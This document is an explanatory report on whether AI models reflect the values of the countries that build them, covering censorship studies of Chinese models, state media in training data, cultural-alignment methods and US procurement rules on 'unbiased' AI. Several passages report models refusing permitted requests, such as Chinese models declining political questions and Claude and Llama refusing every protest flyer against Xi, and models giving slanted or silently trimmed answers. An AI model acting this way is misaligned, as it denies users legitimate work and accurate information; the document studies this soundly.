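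In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. These attacks show that describing AI as a race between nations can make cooperation look disloyal. But they were about contact with Chinese scientists and agreement with their views, so they are little evidence of how Americans treat colleagues of Chinese descent.

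Measuring whether AI rhetoric has affected hiring, visas and security investigations would require records of all three, and some way to separate its effect from that of older suspicions over trade and spying. AI companies do have secrets worth stealing, but they can protect them by limiting every employee's access to the models, regardless of ethnicity.

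## Do models carry the values of the country that made them?

Altman, Xi, Huang and Putin disagree about who should build the world's AI models, but all four assume that a model passes on the values of the place it comes from. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing American and Chinese models, and their results depend heavily on what they count. In April 2025 a US House committee claimed that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85 per cent of its responses to suit the Chinese Communist Party (Taipei Times, 2025). Two academics found that a DeepSeek model refused about 36 per cent of their questions on Chinese politics. A US government centre found that another DeepSeek model repeated misleading party claims in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 5 per cent of those in English.

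All of these figures could be right, because each is based on different questions and a different definition of bias. But the 85 per cent figure can't apply to everything people ask DeepSeek, since most requests for recipes or computer code give it nothing to suppress.

### What the tests measure

The oldest method is to ask models questions from opinion polls. In work that began in 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model questions from international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues found that several OpenAI models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and many researchers now prefer other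 methods. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) that models answer such direct questions inconsistently. Changing the wording or the order of the options can change the answer.

A model asked an open-ended question in English about whether China is an autocracy might reply that China is a one-party state, that its government calls the system a people's democracy, and that most political scientists classify it as authoritarian. A test that accepts only yes or no would record this answer as a yes, and the model would look like a critic of Beijing. If the researcher instead asked whether China is a democracy and listed "yes" first, a model that tends to pick the first option could answer yes again and look like a supporter.

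Suppose the same model leaves out the political scientists when asked in Chinese. A researcher who counts refusals would see no difference between the languages, because the model answered both times. One who counts official talking points might flag "people's democracy" in both answers, unless the grader distinguished reporting a claim from endorsing it. Only a side-by-side comparison would show that the Chinese answer was more favorable to the government.

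### How models describe politicians

Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, without asking for opinions of them. Each model wrote in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each description to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its English description of Snowden as neutral. The researchers had also tagged people with the causes they supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or nationalisation, to work out which causes each model favoured.

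The largest pattern, accounting for 54.7 per cent of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish tended to be more progressive, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian more conservative and nationalist. The language of the question strongly affected the answer, whoever made the model. A second pattern, accounting for 11.3 per cent, separated criticism of China from support for free markets and a world with several centres of power.

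How favorably models described people also varied with the developer's region. Western models gave more favorable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minorities, while Russian models favored people associated with the Soviet Union and traditional morality. The widest gap was between models from Arab countries, which were only two of the 19, and all the others. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

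That last comparison changes both the language and the developer, so it can't show how much each contributes to the gap. The grading may also hide some bias, because a model that presents praise of Xi as fact might grade its own praise as neutral. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology "appears to reflect the worldview of its creators", which is more cautious than their title, and they did not try to identify the causes.

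### Refusals and falsehoods about Chinese politics

A model can also protect a government by not answering questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports how nine models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu took the subjects from events that censors had removed posts about on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model each question in up to 100 separate conversations.

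When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

DeepSeek was also the most likely to be wrong. About 22 per cent of its responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu acknowledge that this may have been an ordinary hallucination by a model trained on too little text about him. BaiChuan, which refused most often, was completely wrong in about 8 per cent of its responses, which is within the American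 range.

Pan and Xu compiled their list in June 2023, so it leaves out anything the government has begun to suppress since then. They chose most of the subjects because Beijing censors them, which is a good way to find Chinese censorship but reveals little about how a model treats other subjects. They did find one case outside politics, though, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao.

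### How the US government counts "CCP narratives"

Some American officials test whether Chinese models agree with Beijing rather than whether they refuse to answer. By July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and comparing the answers with Beijing's official positions, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). That September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. It used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the DeepSeek models gave four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" answers as the American ones. For DeepSeek's V3.1 model,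 the rate of such answers was 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a model's "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of Communist Party talking points it agrees with when asked about a subject. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a talking point. Beijing's account of a border dispute may be partly true, and the American government has its own interest in the matter. A list written by historians from several countries would be easier to trust.

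When it was tested in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI published these low figures although they weaken the American case against Chinese models, which makes its tests more credible. The Spanish and Arabic results are also reassuring for users in Mexico or Egypt. The 26 per cent can't be compared with the 12 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1, because CAISI added questions and talking points between the two tests. NIST's May 2026 report on a newer model, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covers capability and cost but gives no score for censorship.

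In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that R1-0528 was also the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to its release in May 2025, based on data from the non-profit SpeechMap. Because a government centre and a non-profit agree, the result is less likely to come from one tester's choice of questions.

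European officials have found that DeepSeek can defend China's image even when asked about events elsewhere. When Estonian researchers asked it about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, its answer included an unprompted statement that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes neutral answers about Estonia's return to independence in 1991 and more evasive ones about recent events. DeepSeek often declined to discuss a Chinese ambassador's 2023 remark that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law. The service chose these examples itself, so they don't show how often DeepSeek answers this way.

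### Chinese state media in American models

Chinese official language has also entered American models, which are not bound by Chinese law. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with news articles the Chinese state had scripted or had selected for a party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share rose to nearly 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the official phrasing had spread to other parts of the web.

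Companies don't publish what they train on, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive official phrases. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the retrained model called it a democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy". Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the shift therefore comes from training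 on Chinese text of any kind, and the state's scripts add to it.

Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language and unlabelled. On questions about China, they picked the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions, they picked it about half the time, as they would by guessing. When another model was the judge, it picked the Chinese answer 88.2 per cent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were, so slightly softer criticism counts the same as open praise.

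The same pattern appeared across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government when asked in that language instead of English. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and this tilt. The correlation is very strong, but countries with a controlled press differ in other ways too, including how much independent writing exists in their languages. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that recognises censored Chinese writing with 91 per cent accuracy, and also found signs of censorship in every model it covered.

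These findings complicate the view of AI development as a contest over national values. Vietnam is one of the 37 countries, and if it fits the pattern, a student in Hanoi who asks Claude in Vietnamese about the government will get a more favorable answer than if she asks in English. In that case, American AI would be less likely to spread American politics in Vietnam than officials there might fear or dissidents might hope.

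### Data, training, law or filters?

Four causes could explain why models from different countries answer differently. Each should leave its own trace.

| Possible cause | What should follow if it matters |
|---|---|
| Language of the training text | A model from any country gives different answers in different languages |
| Choices in post-training | Companies in the same country produce models with different leanings |
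| Legal duty | Models from one country share gaps on subjects its law restricts, and the gaps grow after the law takes effect |
| Filters on the hosted service | The restriction disappears when someone runs the downloaded model |

There is good evidence that a model's answers depend on the language of the question. Besides the tests of American models, the Policy Genome project asked six models from different countries seven questions about the Ukraine war. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but CEPA reports that several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Russian-language text in the training data is a more likely cause than a rule imposed by China.

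However, most of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models remained when Pan and Xu repeated their questions in English, so language can't be the main cause. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between the two groups.

They also tested whether Chinese models are weaker or more cautious in general. The two groups' results were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects anyone could look up on the censored Chinese search engine Baidu. If a company lacked data or skill, its model would probably have done badly on those questions too. This suggests that the gap on sensitive questions comes from the legal duty to keep certain subjects out of a model's answers.

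The timing fits too, though the evidence is weaker. ChatGLM refused only 10 per cent of the questions, and Pan and Xu used a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The three Chinese models released later refused between 32 and 60 per cent. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the range for Chinese models as 30 to 60 per cent, which leaves out ChatGLM. ChatGLM is only one model, however, and it began in a university, which may have made its developers less cautious.

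Chinese officials have described their own influence on companies, reporting during a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources of data and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu still decline to say that regulation caused the refusals, because they compared models at particular moments and could not observe what happened inside the companies. The law would work through the other three causes anyway, since a company complies by choosing its data, post-training the model or adding a filter.

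Filters account for some of what people see in Chinese apps. Pan and Xu sent their questions through the interface that programmers use, then tried some of the apps by hand. Ernie Bot responded to certain questions with a suggestion to change the subject, then deleted the whole conversation from the user's history. A downloaded model has no such filter, but the security firm Promptfoo found that DeepSeek's open-source model also reflected party policy, according to The Washington Times (2025). The clearest test would be to ask one version of DeepSeek the same questions in the company's app and on a private server, and count how many restrictions appear only in the app.

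### Can further training remove the bias?

Although 6,400 articles can push a model towards Beijing, the little evidence there is suggests that pushing it back is harder. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found in its tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the party calls the guidance of public opinion. The phrase covers shaping what people think as well as blocking forbidden subjects. Waight and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training texts without making the model worse.

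Refusals are probably easier to correct than slanted answers, because a developer can spot a refusal and train the model on a proper answer to the same question. The developer has to know the subject well enough to notice a slant before correcting it.

Retraining a model in one language may not fix its answers in others either. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on official Chinese articles, the effect spread most strongly to languages that share written units with Chinese, such as Japanese. A company that corrected a Chinese model in English would still need to test it in other languages, such as Swahili.

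### American models by the same tests

Most of these tests look for Chinese influence and could not detect American influence. CAISI's list contains the Chinese government's talking points but not the American government's. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares that model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, has a similar limitation. It rates answers for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States, so a model that repeated every American government claim could get a perfect score on both.

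Buyl and colleagues' method is fairer because it starts from thousands of people rather than one government's wrongdoing. It found a pattern in American models, but European models largely shared it, so "Western" is a more accurate label. The German model Teuken, whose makers designed it to reflect European values, was more progressive than almost any other model when it answered in French or Spanish.

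American models do not seem to protect their own government as Chinese ones do. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American, for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*. It asked them for material criticising leaders and governments in five countries that punish such criticism, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and five that mostly allow it, including the United States and Japan. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the countries that punish criticism and 14 per cent of requests about the others, according to the board's *An Export We Don’t Want*.

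Researchers in Australia, where the flyers would have been legal, asked Claude Sonnet 4 for five protest flyers against each of several leaders. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused every flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer against Xi, once explaining that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Osmonbekov (2026) reported these results for Fortune in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Five attempts per leader is few, but a difference between five out of five and none out of five is unlikely to be chance.

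Willingness to attack one's own president is arguably an American value, although many other countries share it. The refusals are harder to call American. In Digital Constitutionalism Network's *DCN Member Nicolas Suzor on How AI May Be Globalising Restrictions*, Suzor cautions that the study does not show why they happened. The cause could be biased training text or unintended effects of safety training. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that the models were also more likely to advise against protesting in countries that restrict speech. The model gave this advice to someone in Australia, though it might be sensible for someone in Riyadh.

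### Differences within one country

A model's country of origin is a good guide to how it handles questions about Chinese politics. In Pan and Xu's comparison, every Chinese model refused to answer more often than every American one. More recently, Messing ranked nine current models by how favourably they answered questions about China, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both Chinese and English. Models from different companies still varied widely. In Pan and Xu's comparison, the refusal rates of two Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, differed by 50 points, while ChatGLM and the American model that refused most were only about seven points apart.

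On broader political questions, a model's country of origin is a much weaker guide to its leanings. Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends of the range of American models. Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's favoured people who supported the United States and Europe, and Baidu's favoured people who supported China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Alibaba was building for foreign customers and Baidu for Chinese ones. If so, the market a company serves may shape its model as much as the company's nationality does.

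*Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested DeepSeek on more than 400 imaginary international crises. The model's choices resembled those of models that earlier tests had found prone to escalation, so they did not reveal a distinctively Chinese way of handling a crisis.

None of these studies divides all the variation between models into shares for country, company and language. That would take many models from each country, all answering the same questions in the same languages, and most countries have only one or two models to test. Two models from the same company can differ more than the averages for whole groups of countries. Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five requests for flyers against the king of Thailand, while Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused no requests for political material about any country in the Oversight Board's test.

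## Can a model be aligned to a nation's values?

A model can pick up a national slant from its training text or from the laws its maker obeys. Pakistan's minister, Nvidia's chief executive and Vladimir Putin want models that are deliberately trained to follow a nation's values. The trainers have to decide whose values to use, because a government's policy, the constitution, the average survey answer and the views of each community can all differ.

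### One question, five answers

In a hypothetical country, lowlanders make up 75 per cent of the population and highlanders 25 per cent. A survey asks whether adults should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. Overall, 60 per cent say yes, but lowlanders split 70 to 30 in favour and highlanders 70 to 30 against. The government wants more people in paid work, so it has built care homes and encourages families to use them. The constitution protects every adult's right to choose where to live. A woman asks the national chatbot whether she should take in her father.

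| What the model follows | What it tells her | Users who would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy | Choose a care home | 60 per cent |
| The constitution | The law leaves the choice to your family | Few, but she still has no advice |
| The majority in the survey | Take him in | 40 per cent |
| The survey, in proportion | "Take him in" in six conversations out of ten, "choose a care home" in the other four | 48 per cent |
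| The majority in her own group | "Take him in" if she is a lowlander, "choose a care home" if she is a highlander | 30 per cent |

The 48 per cent comes from treating the model's answer and the user's opinion as independent draws from the same split, which differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6. So a model that perfectly reproduces the national spread of opinion disagrees with its users more often than one that always repeats the majority view. Such a model would be useful to a pollster, but it would frustrate the woman because it could give her opposite advice on different days.

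Following each group's views does best by this measure, but the model would have to know that she is a highlander or guess it from her name or dialect. It would then tell her what her neighbours think, and she may be asking because she disagrees with them.

Politicians who call for national values rarely say whether they mean those of the government, the people or a particular community. China's content test and Russia's draft test in effect use the government's values, even if their wording suggests the people's. Khawaja's worry about religious identity seems to concern a community's values, but in Pakistan that would leave open which community.

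### Steering by prompt, text, survey or rule

The easiest method is to name a country in the prompt. Yan Tao and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with survey answers from around the world, and also told the models to answer as an average person from each country. With GPT-4 and two of its successors, this brought the models' answers closer to the survey answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. For the rest, it made no difference or made the match worse. Even answers that moved closer could still be far from the survey answers.

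Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar shift in their own model, but some of the answers looked like stereotypes. Stereotypes are hard to avoid when a model has learned about a country mainly from what outsiders wrote about it. Translating the questions into a country's language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers. All these models are now old, and newer ones may imitate nationalities better, but a better imitation of the average Ghanaian would still leave out the differences among Ghanaians.

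Developers can change a model more deeply by continuing the first stage of training on a large body of local text. The model then learns local names, idioms and events, and picks up whatever opinions the text contains. Waight and colleagues showed how well this can work when they trained Llama 2 on Chinese state-scripted articles. Their result also shows a risk for developers who want to capture a people's values, because where the state controls the press, much of the local text comes from the state. A developer trying to represent ordinary Vietnamese people could end up representing the Vietnamese government.

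A more direct method is to train a model on survey answers. *CultureLLM* (Cheng Li and colleagues, 2024) started with 50 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries about their beliefs. The team had a model rephrase each question many times, paired the rephrasings with the typical answers from nine cultures, and fine-tuned models on the results. Across 60 sets of test questions, the fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent and roughly matched GPT-4. However, most of the tests asked the models to recognise things like hate speech and offensive language as local people would. A model can learn what offends people in Turkey without agreeing with them about the family. Using typical answers also builds in the majority view, so a model trained this way for the invented country would not reflect the highlanders' views.

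Developers can also write rules and train the model to follow them. In 2023, to test how much the choice of rules matters, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two sets overlapped by about half. The models did equally well on language and mathematics and had similar leanings on American political questions, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability.

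Written rules have an advantage over the other methods because outsiders can read them and check whether the model complies. But compliance with a vague rule is hard to check. For example, "Respect the elderly" could support either answer to the woman with the ageing father.

### Knowing a country and agreeing with it

Governments often present their national models' test scores as evidence that the models share the nation's values. Most of these scores measure whether a model can use the language and knows local facts. A model could answer every question on a Korean history exam correctly and still express views about children's duties to their parents that are more common in California than in Korea.

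The Indian start-up Sarvam has reported one of the clearer gains in skill. It claimed that the model it adapted from Mistral's improved by an average of 20 per cent on tests in Indian languages, 21.6 per cent in mathematics and 17.6 per cent in programming. These are the company's own figures, and they are gains compared with the original Mistral model rather than the best American one. They don't measure whether the model reflects Indian values.

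Models built for a country don't always do best on that country's exams. In *KMMLU* (2024), Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 35,030 questions from Korean exams, in subjects from law to engineering. The best open model, trained mainly on English and Chinese, got 50.5 per cent right, and open models built for Korean did far worse. GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X, a much larger Korean model from Naver, both scored below 60 per cent. Newer models do much better, but the reason for the ranking probably still holds. Much of what a Korean engineer or accountant has to know is the same everywhere, and a large foreign model has been trained on more text about it.

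Many developers test their models on a translation of MMLU, an English exam, and report the score as a measure of ability in the local language. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2025) found that 28 per cent of the MMLU questions it sampled depended on knowledge of a particular culture. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe. A Ghanaian model could therefore lose marks on a test in Twi for not knowing about American states.

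To measure agreement with local values, a tester has to ask local people what they think, compare the model's answers with theirs, and report how much the people disagreed among themselves. Reporting a single score for "cultural alignment" involves choosing one row of the table above.

### What the American government asks of its suppliers

The US government has tried to influence models' values by restricting which models it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

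The first is "truth-seeking", under which a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is "ideological neutrality", under which a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

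That last exception makes the second principle less strict than it sounds. A supplier can satisfy it partly by disclosure, such as by showing the agency the model's system instructions or the specification the model was trained to follow. A model with disclosed leanings might therefore qualify more easily than one with hidden leanings.

The order gives three examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Smith (2026) criticises the order but accepts that Google's altered images resulted from a bad attempt to correct bias.

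In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to get at least four things from a supplier: its acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; instructions for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

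If an agency needs more information, as it might for a chatbot that will serve the public, it can ask how the supplier instructed the model to handle disputed questions, what its filters block, and how the model performed in tests for bias. One such test uses pairs of prompts, such as a request to praise a Republican senator and the same request about a Democrat. The agency can also ask whether any of the training took place abroad and whether the supplier changed the model to comply with another government's rules, so a supplier would have to disclose any changes it made to satisfy Beijing.

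Vought set no pass mark, unlike the Chinese standard, which requires 90 per cent. Each agency decides whether it has enough evidence. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the supplier has to pay for removing the model. The guidance covers new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages them to comply, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Its tone is calmer than the order's. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that "woke" appears only in the order's title, and Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to DEI.

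The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then had trouble turning the principles into a contract. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned foreign AI and let the government test models with benchmarks it could keep secret. It also said a model must not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", which would have replaced the company's values with the government's. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June version dropped the rule on refusals and softened the ban on foreign AI. However, it would have required suppliers to "ensure" neutrality, where the first draft had asked only for "commercial efforts".

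Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 requires much less. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and that the ban on embedding ideological judgments was removed. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

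Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October, the day after the clause took effect, instead makes compliance with both principles mandatory and provides contract language for enforcing them. Contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. A company that sells the same model to the GSA and the army may therefore have to promise the GSA "reasonable efforts" and the army neutrality.

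### Is neutrality the government's to define?

Critics object first that nobody can tell what counts as ideological. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says, "Ideological content could mean very different things to different people." Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the GSA's retreat reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Her explanation is plausible, since the GSA would have had less reason to drop the requirement if it could have defined neutrality precisely.

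Others think the order does have a definition and that it is partisan. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that companies will in practice have to conform to the administration's ideology. The order does name only one side's ideas as dogma, and it counts incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI.

Suppose an official at a health agency asks a model why a hospital algorithm gave Black patients less care than equally sick white patients. Smith describes a real study of such an algorithm, which predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients. Truth-seeking requires the model to explain this. Many people would call it systemic racism, but a model can explain how the algorithm worked without using the phrase, and can discuss the phrase if the official raises it.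 So the two principles conflict less often than the critics suggest. The bigger risk is that a cautious company will train its model to avoid the subject.

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* calls the policy a violation of free speech and compares it to China's control of AI content. The comparison goes too far, because China's rules bind every company that serves the public there, whereas an American company that ignores the order can still sell to everyone except the federal government. Still, Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, called the American method "softer but still coercive" because companies will censor themselves to keep federal contracts. Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so changes made for officials could also reach ordinary users.

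The administration's main answer to the charge of censorship is that it is only choosing what to buy. The order says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, and it tells the budget office to give suppliers latitude in how they comply. David Sacks, who helped to design the order, told reporters that the contracts would require accuracy and truthfulness and would not let suppliers sacrifice them to ideology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). R Street's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* says that the order is unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, but that letting the government define ideological bias sets a dangerous precedent. The administration's answer is a good one, because any customer may insist on accuracy, but suppliers still can't tell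 from it which answers would lose them a contract.

The government's use of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raises doubts about whether it applies its truth-seeking standard evenly. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that a coalition including Hickok's own organisation gave the budget office examples of Grok output that included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. By any normal reading, this output fails the standard. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet agencies kept expanding their use of Grok, which is on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. The coalition chose its own examples, and the version officials use may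 behave better. The government could settle this by testing that version and publishing the results.

For now, suppliers mostly assess themselves. Hickok objects that they submit their own test scores and that users report bad answers to the company that made the model. She wants independent evaluations, which would also protect suppliers from an official with a grudge. If the testers ran matched pairs of prompts from left and right and published the differences, the test would be closer to neutral than a list that names only one side's ideas as bad, and a future Democratic administration could use it unchanged.

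### What developers will change for a country

Companies that sell one model worldwide face pressure from many governments. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what the company will change for a country's version of ChatGPT. Localisation may affect the language or tone of an answer, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI is testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. An Estonian pupil could get examples from her own textbooks, but the account of the Soviet annexation in 1940 should match the one a pupil in Brazil gets.

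Under OpenAI's policy, if a country's law forces the company to leave something out of ChatGPT's answers, each affected answer will include a notice of what type of information is missing and why. The notice will also identify anything added. This is a serious commitment, because a hidden omission is much harder to notice. But a government that bans a subject may not want people reminded of the ban whenever they ask about it, and the policy doesn't explain what OpenAI would do if the law also prohibited the notice.

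The policy is less clear about questions that facts can't settle. OpenAI also says that a locally relevant model should reflect "cultural norms and values". Whether to take in an elderly father is a matter of norms, so the rule about facts allows a different answer in each country. Elsewhere, the company says it doesn't want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Someone still has to decide what a country's norms are, and a government paying for a national version is likely to want that role.

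The first test may come from the United Arab Emirates. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, OpenAI is reportedly working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT that suits the country's dialect, culture and laws. OpenAI would post-train an existing model. A researcher could check the result against the policy by putting the same few hundred questions to the Emirati and ordinary versions, in the same dialect, and looking for changes not disclosed in ChatGPT's answers.

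These promises about facts and notices apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A ministry that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model has more freedom to slant the answers. It must still observe OpenAI's "red lines", which forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and undermining participation in civic life.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to be fair to people across political and religious divides, to give balanced information on disputed questions, and usually to keep its opinions on heated political subjects to itself. It also warns Claude against false balance where the evidence is clear. Anthropic wrote one constitution for its general models in all countries, though it allows that some specialised models may not fit it. This avoids bargaining with each government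 over values, but it also means that a company in San Francisco decides what fairness requires in countries such as Indonesia. Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour. The model that wrote protest flyers against Trump but refused to write them against Xi was an earlier Claude model.

### Alternatives to a single national answer

Some proposals avoid choosing one set of values for each country. The simplest is to set a minimum standard of human rights. Models could differ on manners, religion or family life, as long as none of them helped anyone persecute or silence people. OpenAI's red lines are a version of this. Such a standard would protect the highlanders in the invented country if the government tried to persecute them.

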